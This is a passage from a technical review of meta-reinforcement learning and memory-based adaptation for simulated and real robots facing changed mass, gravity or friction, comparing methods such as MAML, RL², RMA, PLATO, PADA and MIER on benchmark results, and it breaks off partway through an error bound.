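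A single update sometimes makes a policy much worse. Rahn and colleagues took 600 policies for a simulated ant and applied 1,000 separate training updates to each. For many policies, up to roughly 10% of the updates cut the return to less than half its usual value. The physics was the same as in training.

MAML's updates can also make a policy worse. *The effects of negative adaptation in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2018) tested MAML on target-speed tasks and found that one gradient step significantly lowered the return for HalfCheetah speeds between 0.6 and 1.1 and Ant speeds between 0.6 and 1.6. The initial policy already performed best at these speeds. Outside the training range, the return fell as target speeds got further from the range, but the effect of the step stayed mostly constant, so one step did not make up for the growing difficulty.

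Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested what happens when adaptation continues for much longer. They trained MAML on one set of goals or bodies and adapted it to a task outside that set. A score of 1 means it matched the return of a policy trained from scratch on the new task with the same budget, and 0 means it did no better than an untrained policy. They ran the same test on the recurrent method RL², both with fixed weights and with continued gradient training.

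| New task | Steps for gradient training | MAML | RL², fixed weights | RL², continued training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move to a new goal | 2 million | 0.80 | −0.49 | 0.52 |
| The same, with reward only near the goal | 5 million | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| HalfCheetah, new speed | 2 million | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.78 |
| HalfCheetah, from target speed to direction | 5 million | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| Between HalfCheetah and Ant | 10 million | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.39 |

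MAML usually recovered, even when the body changed from a HalfCheetah to an Ant or vice versa. But the smallest budget was 2 million steps, enough for 500 updates of the size Finn and colleagues used. The scores also use the best point on each smoothed learning curve, so they don't reflect any later decline.

MAML failed completely when the agent received a reward only near the goal. The agent kept searching where the training goals had been and never found a reward, so the gradient was zero throughout adaptation. Changing a robot's mass rarely removes the reward so completely, but a robot that falls in every episode has a milder form of the same problem.

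RL² improved on every task once its weights could change too. VariBAD, which infers a description of the task from recent experience, matched MAML's 0.99 on new HalfCheetah speeds when Xiong and colleagues continued its training. Continued gradient descent is therefore an advantage over methods with fixed weights, but it isn't unique to MAML. A user can also fine-tune a domain-randomization policy, although some of these policies got worse with adaptation in the puck experiments.

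### Sensitivity to the training tasks

The choice of training tasks can make MAML unstable even before it is given an unfamiliar target. In *Curriculum in Gradient-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Mehta, Deleu and colleagues (2020) trained a policy to move a point from the centre of a plane to a goal. They kept the settings of Finn and colleagues and changed only the range of the training goals. They then tested the policy, after one gradient step, on goals with coordinates from −2 to 2.

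| Training range for each goal coordinate | Random seeds that converged |
|---|---|
| −0.3 to 0.3 | 3 of 5 |
| −0.5 to 0.5 (the original range) | 5 of 5 |
| −1 to 1 | 2 of 5 |
| −2 to 2 | 1 of 5 |

The widest range included every test goal but gave the worst result. With only five seeds per range, the difference between 5 and 3 could easily be due to chance, but the difference between 5 and 1 probably is not. The other settings came from experiments on the original range, so retuning the step size might have made some of the failed runs succeed.

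When an Ant had to walk to a goal, performance was stable for all the training ranges that Mehta and colleagues tried. But in a more complex task, where a humanoid had to run in a given direction, even mirror-image ranges gave different results. Training on headings from 0 to 180 degrees gave an average return of 221 at 30 degrees, while training on 180 to 360 degrees gave 81 at the mirror-image heading of 330.

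On the humanoid, the gradient step tended to preserve performance in directions where the policy already did well, but the return often stagnated or fell further in directions where it did badly. If the same holds for changed physics, adaptation will be least reliable where the policy performs worst before adapting.

Mehta and colleagues tried to stabilize MAML with a modified form of active domain randomization, which focused training on tasks where a discriminator could distinguish episodes before adaptation from those after it. This helped on the simple navigation task but did not stop the harmful updates on the humanoid.

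In *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark*, Atamuradov (2025) used MAML with TRPO to train a policy on manipulation tasks for a simulated robot arm. The final success rate was 21.0% on the training tasks and 13.2% on five new ones. Early in training, the policy did better on the new tasks, but its success on them later levelled off and then fell slightly, while its success on the training tasks kept rising.

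The size of the gap is uncertain. The paper lists eight training tasks, and their individual success rates average 25.4%, not 21.0%. It also does not give the number of training runs. Most of the success on new tasks came from closing a door, which had a 42% success rate and resembles the training task of opening one. The other four new tasks averaged 6%.

Neither Mehta and colleagues nor Atamuradov varied gravity or mass, so their results show how MAML can fail but not how large a change in physics it can handle. Atamuradov's tests also show that more gradient steps don't always help. The arm's return kept improving over three steps when it had to close a door, but when it had to open a drawer or place an object on a shelf, the first step helped and later ones added little or lowered the return.

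## Can a policy adapt through memory instead of gradient steps?

A policy with memory can adapt to a heavier body within seconds without changing its weights. Its network receives either a window of recent observations and actions or a hidden state, which is a set of numbers that a recurrent network updates at every time step. The policy can learn to use this input to compare the torques it sent with the movement that followed. By contrast, MAML's gradient step usually needs thousands of simulator steps and measured rewards.

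Developers train such a policy with ordinary domain randomization, and the objective is still the average return over the training range. Only the input changes, from the latest observation to the whole history:

a_t = π(s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_t).

Domain randomization with memory is a form of meta-learning. Training over many dynamics serves as meta-training, and hidden-state updates replace MAML's inner loop. The network learns to estimate mass or friction because better estimates lead to higher returns.

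### Working out the mass from recent motion

In the single-joint example, a policy can adapt after one step. A torque a accelerates a joint of relative mass m at a rate of a/m, and the target acceleration is 1. If the policy remembers a torque a and the acceleration y that followed, it can compute the mass as a/y, and a torque equal to that mass is ideal from then on. With masses of 0.5 and 1.5, the best memoryless policy loses 0.20 per step on average throughout the episode, while a policy with memory needs to lose that much only on the first step.

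Real measurements are noisy. If each observed acceleration has an error with standard deviation σ, a least-squares estimate of 1/m from n steps has a standard error of

σ / √(a₁² + a₂² + … + a_n²).

With σ = 0.3 and torques of 0.6, the error is 0.5 after one step and 0.1 after 25 steps, or 1.25 seconds in HalfCheetah. The policy can learn little about the mass from small torques, but a running gait constantly produces large ones, so the policy hardly needs to explore.

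A policy cannot distinguish some parameter changes from its history. For example, extra mass and weaker motors have the same effect on motion, by the scaling argument, but the policy doesn't need to distinguish them because both require the same actions. Extra mass and extra gravity require different gaits, and the policy can use its history to tell them apart. In the air, extra mass doesn't change how fast the centre of mass falls, but it makes the joints respond less to each torque.

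Memory can help outside the training range even if the estimate does not extrapolate. Suppose training covers masses from 0.7 to 1.3, and the policy with memory treats any heavier body as 1.3 and any lighter one as 0.7. Once it has an estimate, its reward per step is:

| Relative mass | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless policy | −0.77 | −0.004 | −0.08 | −0.14 | −0.28 |
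| Memory, estimate limited to 0.7–1.3 | −0.16 | 0 | 0 | −0.02 | −0.12 |

When the mass is doubled, the limited estimate removes more than half of the loss. A real network could do worse, because training does not determine its output for histories unlike any in its training data.

### RL² and rapid motor adaptation

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways to train the context, the policy's internal estimate of the current dynamics. The training signal can come from the return, from the true physical parameters, or from predicting how the body will move.

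| Training signal | Example | Needs true parameters in training? | Uses rewards in the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | RL² | no | yes, as an input |
| True parameters | rapid motor adaptation | yes | no |
| Prediction of motion | a model of the next state | no | not for the dynamics |

RL², which Duan and colleagues introduced in 2016, relies on the return alone. Hoppmann and Scholz call it the first landmark among memory-based meta-learners. Its training repeats these steps:

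1. Draw a value of the physical parameters ξ and clear the hidden state.
2. Run an episode. At each step the network receives the current state, the previous action, the previous reward and a flag that marks the end of an episode.
3. Put the body back in its starting pose, but keep the hidden state and the physics, and run another episode. A group of such episodes is a trial.
4. Update the weights with an ordinary algorithm to raise the total return of the trial.

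Because training maximizes return over the whole trial, the policy can learn to explore during part of the first episode if this raises later returns. At test time only the hidden state changes, and Xiong and colleagues found that this was rarely enough to adapt to unfamiliar tasks.

Rapid motor adaptation (RMA), which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses the fact that a simulator's true parameters are available during training. In its first phase, a network μ compresses them into a context z = μ(ξ), and reinforcement learning trains a policy π(s, z) that receives this context. In the second phase, an encoder φ learns to reproduce the context from recent states and actions by minimizing

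| φ(recent history) − μ(ξ) |².

Only the encoder and the policy run in the target. The encoder has a much clearer training signal than RL² does, because training compares its output with a correct answer at every time step. It also has to estimate only how the parameters affect the context, so two bodies that need the same actions can share a context. However, the developer has to choose the parameters in advance. If they are mass and friction, no combination of their values describes a broken joint.

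None of the experiments below includes MAML. They show what memory adds to domain randomization, but not whether it works better than gradient steps.

### The 2018 benchmark

Packer and colleagues also tested RL² in their benchmark. Besides HalfCheetah and Hopper, it contains four small control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The random versions of the two bodies used these ranges, with the default in brackets:

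| Body | Motor power | Torso density | Joint friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.70 to 1.10 (0.90) | 750 to 1,250 (1,000) | 0.5 to 1.1 (0.8) |
| Hopper | 0.60 to 0.90 (0.75) | 750 to 1,250 (1,000) | 0.5 to 1.1 (0.8) |

Changing the density affects only the torso, so total mass varied by less than 25% in either direction. Every method trained for 15,000 episodes, which RL² grouped into 7,500 trials of two episodes each. In testing, only the second episode of each trial counted, so the RL² policy had a full episode to identify the physics.

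The learning algorithms were PPO and A2C (advantage actor-critic), and EPOpt added training on the worst episodes. These are the average success rates over the six environments:

| Method | Memory | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | none | 78% | 71% | 48% |
| EPOpt-PPO | none | 85% | 85% | 59% |
| A2C | none | 78% | 77% | 64% |
| PPO | within an episode | 27% | 41% | 22% |
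| A2C | within an episode | 81% | 72% | 61% |
| RL²-PPO | across two episodes | 22% | 30% | 21% |
| RL²-A2C | across two episodes | 46% | 46% | 34% |

Memory did not help on average, and RL² did much worse than the best memoryless methods. Packer and colleagues attribute this mainly to the recurrent network, since ordinary PPO also trained badly with it. That explanation fits PPO better than A2C, which reached 72% on interpolation with a recurrent network and fell to 46% only when RL²'s extra inputs and longer memory were added.

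The training budget was also small. Training on HalfCheetah lasted 15,000 episodes, or at most 15 million steps, which is about 5% of what Gao and Sener later gave each method. The benchmark is good evidence that RL² was hard to train in 2018, but weaker evidence about what a well-trained policy with memory can do.

The results for the two walking bodies differ a lot:

| Method | HalfCheetah, interpolation | HalfCheetah, extrapolation | Hopper, interpolation | Hopper, extrapolation |
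|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no memory | 95% | 39% | 40% | 10% |
| EPOpt-PPO, no memory | 99% | 53% | 81% | 21% |
| A2C, no memory | 92% | 41% | 11% | 2% |
| A2C, memory within an episode | 75% | 43% | 10% | 1% |
| RL²-A2C | 62% | 41% | 0% | 0% |

RL²-A2C never learned to cover the required 20 metres on Hopper, even with the default physics, so its scores of zero there reflect a failure to train rather than a failure to adapt. On HalfCheetah it succeeded in 88% of default episodes, and its extrapolation score matched that of memoryless A2C. Its best result was on a pendulum, where it scored 100% on interpolation and 82% on extrapolation. Memoryless A2C scored 100% and 90%, so memory gave no advantage even where RL² trained well.

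Two of the three parts of the extrapolation score come from policies trained on fixed dynamics. The third is the success rate of policies trained on the random version and tested on the extreme one, and Packer and colleagues do not report it separately.

The published scores do set a minimum for that rate, because no success rate can exceed 100%. The missing rate must be at least the cube of the extrapolation score when both are written as fractions. On HalfCheetah, this gives at least 6% for PPO, 7% for RL²-A2C and 15% for EPOpt-PPO. On Hopper, the minimum is about 1% for EPOpt-PPO and 0.1% for PPO. These minimums are far too low to rank the methods outside the training range.

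MountainCar, where a weak car must climb a hill, also inflates the averages. PPO scored 90% on extrapolation there, higher than its 84% on interpolation. Packer and colleagues found that the extreme version contained many cars with strong engines, which climb easily.

### When does an explicit estimate help?

A recurrent network may contain information about the mass without using it well. PrivilegedDreamer, by Byrd and colleagues, therefore estimates the hidden parameter explicitly. It extends DreamerV2, which learns a recurrent model of the environment and trains its policy on simulated experience from that model. PrivilegedDreamer adds a second recurrent network that estimates the parameter from past states and actions, and learns from the parameter's true value during training. The learned model and the policy both receive the estimates as inputs.

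| Task | What varied | SAC | DreamerV2 | PrivilegedDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running on two legs | ground friction, 0.05 to 4.5 | 475 | 716 | 766 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | mass, 10% to 200% | 455 | 289 | 563 |
| Throwing a ball | ball mass, 20% to 100% | 946 | 706 | 789 |
| Sorting objects | object mass, 20% to 100% | 75 | 168 | 555 |
| Moving a point to a target | motor strength, 100% to 200% | 393 | 488 | 670 |

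On the running task, DreamerV2 reached 93% of PrivilegedDreamer's score. Its ordinary recurrent memory was apparently enough to handle a ninety-fold range of friction, although DreamerV2 also differs from SAC in other ways. The explicit estimate made a large difference in sorting and in the point task, where the target depends on the hidden parameter. The pendulum scores varied so much between runs that the ranking of the methods is uncertain.

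The separate estimator seems important. When Byrd and colleagues instead predicted the parameter from DreamerV2's own memory and passed the prediction to the policy, it scored only 181 in sorting. These results suggest that explicit estimation would help less for a walking robot, whose goal stays the same when its mass changes.

### Tests at half and double mass

*Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* compares RMA and SAC with domain randomization against a context that does not use the true parameters. Its method, Latent Dynamics Geometries (LDG), gives an encoder the recent states and actions. The encoder learns from the return, from predicting the next state and from a contrastive loss, which compares contexts in pairs. If histories i and j come from the same dynamics, their loss is

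−log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/λ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/λ) ],

where sim is the cosine similarity between two contexts, λ is a constant and the sum runs over the other histories in the batch. The loss falls when histories from the same dynamics have similar contexts and other histories have different ones. Training needs to know which histories share the same physics, but not what the mass or friction is.

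The aim is to prevent a small change in the physics from causing a large change in behaviour. Let D be the distance between the distributions of histories under two dynamics. Let L_E limit how far the average context moves per unit of D, let δ limit how far one context strays from its average, and let L_π limit how strongly the policy reacts to its context. In any given state, the distance between the two sets of action probabilities is then at most

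L_π (L_E D + 2δ).

An encoder can reduce this part of the loss to zero by always producing the same context, but the policy then has no useful memory. The loss therefore also pushes the contexts for different dynamics apart. In a test on Ant with joint damping at 220% of normal, the contrastive version achieved a return of 4,789, compared with 2,612 for a version that only limited the encoder's sensitivity.

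For HalfCheetah and Hopper, the study changed the body's mass to values outside the training distribution. According to its description of the test, mass did not vary at all in training. The policies had to rely on experience with other varied properties, which included motor strength in the full set-up. The average returns over five random seeds were:

| Body and policy | 50% mass | 100% mass | 200% mass | Return kept at 200% |
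|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, SAC with domain randomization | 5,375 | 5,753 | 3,705 | 64% |
| HalfCheetah, RMA with true parameters | 6,542 | 9,589 | 5,676 | 59% |
| HalfCheetah, RMA with encoder | 7,123 | 9,281 | 5,615 | 60% |
| HalfCheetah, LDG | 5,999 | 8,022 | 5,284 | 66% |
| Hopper, SAC with domain randomization | 778 | 3,011 | 809 | 27% |
| Hopper, RMA with true parameters | 625 | 2,545 | 2,747 | 108% |
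| Hopper, RMA with encoder | 3,092 | 3,102 | 563 | 18% |
| Hopper, LDG | 3,154 | 3,434 | 1,349 | 39% |

On HalfCheetah, the RMA encoder scored 61% more than domain randomization at normal mass and 52% more at double mass. Both policies lost a similar share of their return when the mass doubled, so memory made the cheetah faster in general but no more tolerant of extra weight.

The results were different on Hopper. At half mass, both policies that used recent motion kept more than 90% of their return, while domain randomization lost about three quarters of its return. At double mass, the RMA encoder did worse than domain randomization, and LDG did only moderately better than domain randomization.

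At half mass, the RMA encoder also scored about five times as high as the policy with the true parameters, although it was trained to reproduce that policy's context. If mass never varied in training, the true value of 0.5 was an unfamiliar input. The encoder instead received the light body's motion, which may have resembled that of a normal body with strong motors, and that would call for similar actions. This does not explain the result at double mass, where the true parameters worked far better. The study does not report the spread between seeds for these scores, and returns on Hopper varied widely in its other tests, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

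Inside the training range, memory did not always beat domain randomization either. The RMA encoder returned 6,636 on HalfCheetah, compared with 4,266 for domain randomization, but on Ant it returned 4,108 against 4,730. LDG beat domain randomization on all four bodies and had the highest average return on all of them except HalfCheetah. The study suggests that LDG's smooth contexts may suppress the quick, forceful reactions that a fast HalfCheetah gait needs.

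A context can also track changes during an episode. When the physics shifted slightly every 200 steps, LDG's return on Ant was 3,462, compared with 2,044 for domain randomization. But after one of Ant's motors failed, domain randomization did best, with a return of 1,533, compared with 1,003 for LDG and 72 for the RMA encoder.

On Walker2d and Ant, LDG learned best from a short history of the last 50 steps, and both 10 and 70 steps gave worse results. At the usual control rates, 50 steps last 0.4 seconds for Walker2d and 2.5 seconds for Ant. Another baseline searched for the best RMA context by trial and error in the target environment, using about 42,000 samples per setting in the tests inside the training range. At double mass, its return on HalfCheetah was 2,965, little more than half the encoder's.

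### Mass and friction beyond the training band

An encoder may recognize an unusually heavy body correctly and still pass the policy a context that the policy has never received. Jeong, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, try to solve this problem for offline learning, which uses stored experience instead of running new episodes. Their method, PLATO, creates unfamiliar contexts during training by moving known ones outwards:

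z′ = z + α σ_d (d/d̄)² n.

Here d is the context's distance from the average context, d̄ and σ_d are the mean and standard deviation of these distances, n is the direction away from the average context, and α scales the move. Because the distance is squared, doubling it quadruples the size of the move.

Several learned models then simulate short episodes with the new context. If their predictions for a step disagree by an amount u, the policy update weights that step by 1/(1 + λu), where λ is a constant. The policy therefore learns less from simulated experience that is probably wrong.

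Jeong and colleagues scaled either the mass or the ground friction of Hopper and a two-legged walker. They trained with factors from 0.66 to 1.52, and their tests outside this range used factors from 0.44 to 0.53 and from 1.95 to 2.25. The five baselines also infer a context, but they train the policy only on contexts from the training tasks.

| Body and property | PLATO, inside | PLATO, outside | Average of five baselines, inside | Average of five baselines, outside |
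|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mass | 584 | 508 | 520 | 441 |
| Hopper, friction | 526 | 369 | 524 | 351 |
| Walker, mass | 507 | 401 | 313 | 325 |
| Walker, friction | 682 | 649 | 428 | 380 |

PLATO had the highest average return outside the band in all four cases. On Hopper, it led the best baseline by 14 points for mass and 3 for friction, both well within the variation between seeds. Its lead was clearest for the walker's friction, where it scored 649 against the best baseline's 454.

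With bodies at roughly half or double their normal mass, the baselines lost 15% of their return on Hopper and none on the walker. The losses may be this small because the episodes lasted only 200 steps, or 1.6 seconds at Gymnasium's control rate. A gait that became unstable after that would not reduce the return.

The reason PLATO succeeds when mass changes is also uncertain. The method assumes that unfamiliar dynamics have contexts farther from the average than familiar ones do. Jeong and colleagues confirmed this in three tasks with changed goals. But in the only changed-physics task they checked, which varied the walker's mass, the unfamiliar contexts were 13% closer to the average than the familiar ones. They attribute PLATO's advantage there to the weighting by disagreement. When they removed the weighting, returns fell on all six tasks tested, with the largest drops where the physics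 had changed.

### Gravity and wind on a humanoid

Grigsby and colleagues tested a learned context on a simulated G1 humanoid that had to copy recorded human movements. Training varied gravity from 80% to 120% of normal and added wind of random strength and direction. The policies were behaviour foundation models, which learn a broad range of movements without a reward for any specific task. The context came from a sequence model that learned to predict the robot's next state and to infer which action caused a given change.

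The error below is the average distance of the joints from their intended positions, so lower is better:

| Training | Inside the training range | Outside the training range |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed gravity, no wind | 117.2 | 194.7 |
| Randomized, no learned context | 132.7 | 151.6 |
| Randomized, context from predicting the full next state | 125.3 | 149.3 |
| Randomized, context from predicting a compressed next state | 121.5 | 145.9 |

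Inside the training range, randomization without a learned context raised the error by 15.5. An increase is usual when one policy has to compromise across different dynamics, and the better learned context removed 72% of it.

Outside the training range, randomization alone reduced the error by 43.1, and the better context reduced it by another 5.7. Most of the improvement under unfamiliar gravity and wind therefore came from varying the training dynamics. But this comparison may understate the value of memory, because the robot's observations already included a short history of its movements and actions.

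## What recovers performance outside the training range?

Learning from the target dynamics is the best-supported way to recover performance so far. On HalfCheetah, PADA beat domain randomization in all six tests outside the training range, although only PADA had target data. A developer with no target data can still devote a larger share of training to difficult dynamics. When there is only a little target data, experience from the source dynamics can partly make up for the shortage.

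### Training more on difficult dynamics

EPOpt updates the policy on the worst episodes of each batch, so it has to simulate many episodes that it then discards. *Fast and Robust* reduces this waste by predicting which dynamics will be difficult before simulating them. Its method, PDTS (posterior and diversity synergized task sampling), repeats these steps:

1. Train a small network on the physical parameters and losses (negative returns) of the latest batch.
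2. Draw candidate values of ξ from the training range, 64 times as many as the next batch needs.
3. Predict the loss of every candidate. The prediction includes a random component that reflects the network's uncertainty, so poorly explored candidates sometimes score high.
4. Choose the batch that maximizes Σ ℓ(ξᵢ) + γ Σ |ξᵢ − ξⱼ|², where ℓ is the predicted loss and γ sets how much the distances between the chosen parameters count.
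5. Simulate only the chosen dynamics, update the policy, and record the real losses.

The same procedure works for domain randomization, where ℓ is the loss of the current policy, and for MAML, where ℓ is the loss after the inner update. With MAML, a heavy body that makes the initial policy fall therefore does not count as difficult if one gradient step fixes the gait.

The distance term prevents the batch from filling with near-copies of one difficult case. Without it, every batch would come from the hardest sixty-fourth of the candidates. MPTS (model predictive task sampling), an earlier method without this term, collapsed on a Walker2d target-speed task even when the candidate pool was only eight times the batch size.

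The gains from PDTS are largest on the hardest dynamics. Compared with uniform sampling, PDTS with domain randomization raised the average return on the hardest 10% of test dynamics by more than 8% on two robot arms and by 73% on the landing game. *Fast and Robust* also combined PDTS with PEARL, a meta-learning method that infers a context from recent experience. This raised the average return on the hardest 5% of tasks from 1,118 to 1,296 on a HalfCheetah with varying mass. With MAML, PDTS outperformed the other sampling methods by more than 15% on the hardest tasks in every task set except a HalfCheetah with varying mass and target speed.

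*Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling*, from October 2026, corrects a delay in such predictors, which learn from losses measured on the current policy but select tasks to train the policy that follows the next update. This delay can add an error of up to LηG, where L is the most a task's loss can change per unit change in the weights, η is the step size and G is the maximum gradient size. The paper's method, ICRPM, takes the latest batch of parameters and losses as input and learns to predict the losses in the following batch. If it captures the current trend, the remaining error from the delay is at most (β/2)η²G², where β limits how fast the gradient changes, so halving the step size quarters the error bound instead of halving it.

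The paper gives these average returns on the hardest 10% of dynamics for two domain-randomization tasks, with standard errors over ten runs:

| How training selects dynamics | Landing game | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly | 185.5 ± 30.4 | 70.1 ± 1.4 |
| By emphasizing the hardest simulated tasks | 96.8 ± 36.6 | 72.9 ± 1.0 |
| By predicted difficulty (MPTS) | 251.8 ± 4.1 | 75.7 ± 1.1 |
| By predicted difficulty after the next update (ICRPM) | 265.8 ± 2.1 | 78.3 ± 0.7 |

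Emphasizing the hardest simulated tasks nearly halved the score on the landing game, so how they are selected matters a lot. ICRPM also helped MAML on the hardest tasks, but those tasks varied the target speed or goal rather than the dynamics.

These scores all come from inside the training range. Only *Fast and Robust* tests outside it, on the landing game. Training covered engine strengths from 4 to 20, and the test used strengths from 1 to 4 and from 20 to 23. PDTS lost less return than the other sampling methods, most clearly with the weakest engines, which are also the most difficult.

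The single-joint example suggests why the benefit may extend in only one direction. With masses from 70% to 130%, the action with the best average reward is 0.94 and the action with the best worst-case reward is 0.91. Switching from 0.94 to 0.91 improves the reward from −0.77 to −0.67 at half mass but lowers it from −0.28 to −0.30 at double mass. Light bodies are harder for this policy, so extra training on difficult cases prepares it for even lighter bodies and makes it slightly worse on heavy ones. A developer who expects a heavy payload should check which end of the range is difficult before relying on this method.

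### PADA: reproducing the source motion

PADA, the method of Song and colleagues, copies the source motion instead of searching for the best gait in the target. It needs the source policy π_s and a function f_s that gives the next state in the source, which can be the simulator itself or a network trained on old data. It then learns a deviation model

δ(s, a) ≈ s′ − f_s(s, π_s(s)),

where s′ is the state that follows action a in the target. The deviation is zero if action a moves the body exactly as the source policy would have moved it in the source. At each time step, PADA does the following:

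1. It draws 200 actions around the source policy's action and predicts the deviation for each.
2. It keeps the 40 actions with the smallest deviations, draws 200 new ones around them, and repeats this for ten rounds.
3. It carries out the average of the final 40 actions. With a probability of 1%, it takes a random action instead.
4. It stores the result and regularly retrains δ on all the target data collected so far.

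In the single-joint example, a torque of 1 gives a normal body an acceleration of 1. On a body with 150% of normal mass, the same torque gives only 0.67, a deviation of −0.33. With an accurate model, the search finds a torque of 1.5, if the motors can produce it. PADA does not need to estimate the mass or measure a reward.

Searching over actions takes time, so Song and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the chosen actions. This network learned roughly as well as the full search and runs faster on a robot.

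### When can target actions reproduce the source motion?

PADA depends on an assumption called adaptability. For every state s and source action a, some target action a′ must satisfy

‖ p_s(· | s, a) − p_t(· | s, a′) ‖ ≤ ε,

where p_s and p_t are the source and target dynamics and ε is small. Song and colleagues proved that if the target has A possible actions, then after T rounds of data collection, one of the learned policies produces trajectories whose distribution differs from the source's by at most

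O( H A / √T + H E[ε] ),

where H is the episode length. More data reduces the first term but not the second. Over 1,000 steps, an average ε of just 0.001 is enough to make the second term about as large as the greatest possible difference between two distributions.

The proof also covers continuous actions, but the first term then shrinks much more slowly. With HalfCheetah's six torques, it falls as T to the power −1/14, so halving it would take 16,384 times as many rounds. In practice, PADA converged far faster, within 10,000 to 50,000 target steps, which is 8 to 42 minutes of running for HalfCheetah.

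By the scaling argument from the first section, adaptability holds under changed mass whenever the motors are strong enough for the old gait. Changed gravity is harder because motor torques can't change how fast the centre of mass falls while the body is in the air. At double gravity, each airborne HalfCheetah step of 0.05 seconds adds 0.49 metres per second more downward speed than normal gravity would, whatever action PADA chooses.

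PADA's returns only partly fit this analysis. They were higher under changed mass than under changed gravity at 50%, 80% and 150%, but lower at 120% and 200%. The analysis also cannot explain the losses at half mass, where a near-perfect copy should be possible. An inaccurate deviation model more likely caused those losses.

Copying the source also limits how much PADA can improve performance. A lighter body might be able to run faster than the normal one, but copying the source perfectly would keep it at the old speed.

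Song and colleagues tested whether the search would work better with the true reward. They trained a model to predict it and chose the action with the highest predicted reward one step ahead. This version plateaued at a lower return. An action that gains the most speed now may cause a fall later, whereas the source policy's next state already reflects its long training.

PADA reached the highest return of the adaptation methods on seven of eight tasks, which used HalfCheetah, Ant and a simple robot arm. A method that learns which action leads from one state to another needed about five times as much data from the target environment as PADA, and an imitation-learning method and PPO each needed about 30 times as much.

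The exception was an Ant with strong random motor noise, where all the adaptation methods did badly. This noise violates the adaptability assumption because the policy must choose its action before the noise occurs.

PADA also coped with several changes at once, in one test with gravity at 80%, mass at 120% and friction at 90% of their usual values, and in another with 15 parameters each changed by up to 10%. The three-parameter test is milder than it looks because the lower gravity offsets the added mass. The motors need only 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96 times the usual torque to produce the same strides at a slower pace.

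### MIER: relabelling old experience

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning Robust to Distributional Shift via Model Identification and Experience Relabeling* describes MIER, which adapts a policy through a model of the dynamics and rewards. MIER can learn new behaviour instead of copying an old gait. It uses the model to train a policy, whereas GrBAL plans each action with its adapted model.

The model predicts the next state and reward from the current state, the action and a context φ of five numbers. The network's weights θ stay fixed in the inner update, which changes only the context:

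φ′ = φ + α ∇_φ E[ log p(s′, r | s, a; θ, φ) ].

Meta-training chooses θ and the initial context φ so that a few update steps give accurate predictions. The policy receives the updated context φ′ as an input and learns with SAC. If the target resembles the training tasks, the robot only has to collect some data and update its context.

Outside the training range, that context may be unfamiliar to the policy, the same problem that PLATO addresses. MIER therefore continues to train the policy:

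1. Collect 400 transitions in the target, which is two episodes of 200 steps.
2. Adapt the context, and in some tasks the model's weights too, with more gradient steps.
3. Take states from the experience stored during meta-training.
4. In each of these states, let the policy choose a new action and let the adapted model predict the next state and reward.
5. Train the policy on this relabelled experience, then repeat steps 3 to 5.

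The old states cover a much wider range of postures than 400 target transitions could. The model predicts only one step from each old state, so its errors do not accumulate as they would in a long simulated episode. MIER sets aside a fifth of the target data to check the model, and relabels experience only if the model's error on that data is low enough.

Adapting SAC's value function directly with MAML would be simpler, but it would take far more inner updates than the few MAML normally uses. Each update passes value information back by only one time step, so a 200-step episode would need about 200 updates. In the paper's experiments, this approach never worked, even on the easiest task.

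### Tests with reversed joints

The tests of changed dynamics reversed the controls of some joints, so a torque command pushed those joints the opposite way. HalfCheetah meta-training reversed three of the first five joints at a time and never the sixth. Every test reversed the sixth joint and two others. The Ant experiments did the same with four of eight joints, reversing the eighth only in testing.

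On HalfCheetah, MIER did substantially better than MAML, PEARL and GrBAL by updating only the context, and relabelling improved its result further. On Ant, MIER did about as well as PEARL when it updated only the context, and better than PEARL when it also used relabelling.

The comparison with MAML is weak evidence. Each method had 1.5 million steps of meta-training on HalfCheetah and 2.5 million on Ant, less than 2% of the largest budget in the original MAML experiments. The result shows that MIER learns from much less simulation, but it doesn't show that MIER would outperform a fully trained MAML policy. The comparison also used only three random seeds and didn't include a domain-randomization policy.

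It is also unclear how well MIER learned about the newly reversed joint. For these tests, the paper lists ten gradient steps on the context and none on the model's weights, so the context's five numbers had to represent a reversal that never occurred in training. If they could not, the relabelled experience would have been inaccurate for that joint. But part of the improvement could have come from learning the pattern of the other five HalfCheetah joints, which was also new, with two reversed instead of three.

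Relabelling also helped in tests with changed goals, where the model only had to learn a new reward. When training speeds ranged from 0 to 1.5 metres per second and test speeds from 2.5 to 3, MIER did better than all the earlier methods. Every method's returns still fell as the tasks moved further from the training range.

### Retraining a walking robot in a learned model

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, retrained a policy for a real two-legged robot in a learned model of its new dynamics. Their tests, published in November 2026, included a payload of up to 80% of the robot's own weight and an oiled floor. With that payload, the motors may need up to 1.8 times the usual torque for the same strides. Their method has four phases:

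1. Train a policy in a randomized simulator, and at the same time train a network to predict the robot's motion.
2. Run several versions of the policy on the real robot under the new conditions and record what happens.
3. Adjust the network to the recordings.
4. Freeze the network and train the policy inside it with PPO, without using the real robot again.

The network predicts body rotation, tilt, and joint angles and velocities from the last 16 time steps. A separate branch predicts quantities available only in the simulator, such as foot forces and the body's forward speed. Phase 3 leaves this branch unchanged because the real recordings contain no correct values for those quantities.

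Dai and colleagues split the network's error in the target into two parts:

error ≤ ‖ f − p̄ ‖ + ‖ (f′ − f) − (p_t − p̄) ‖.

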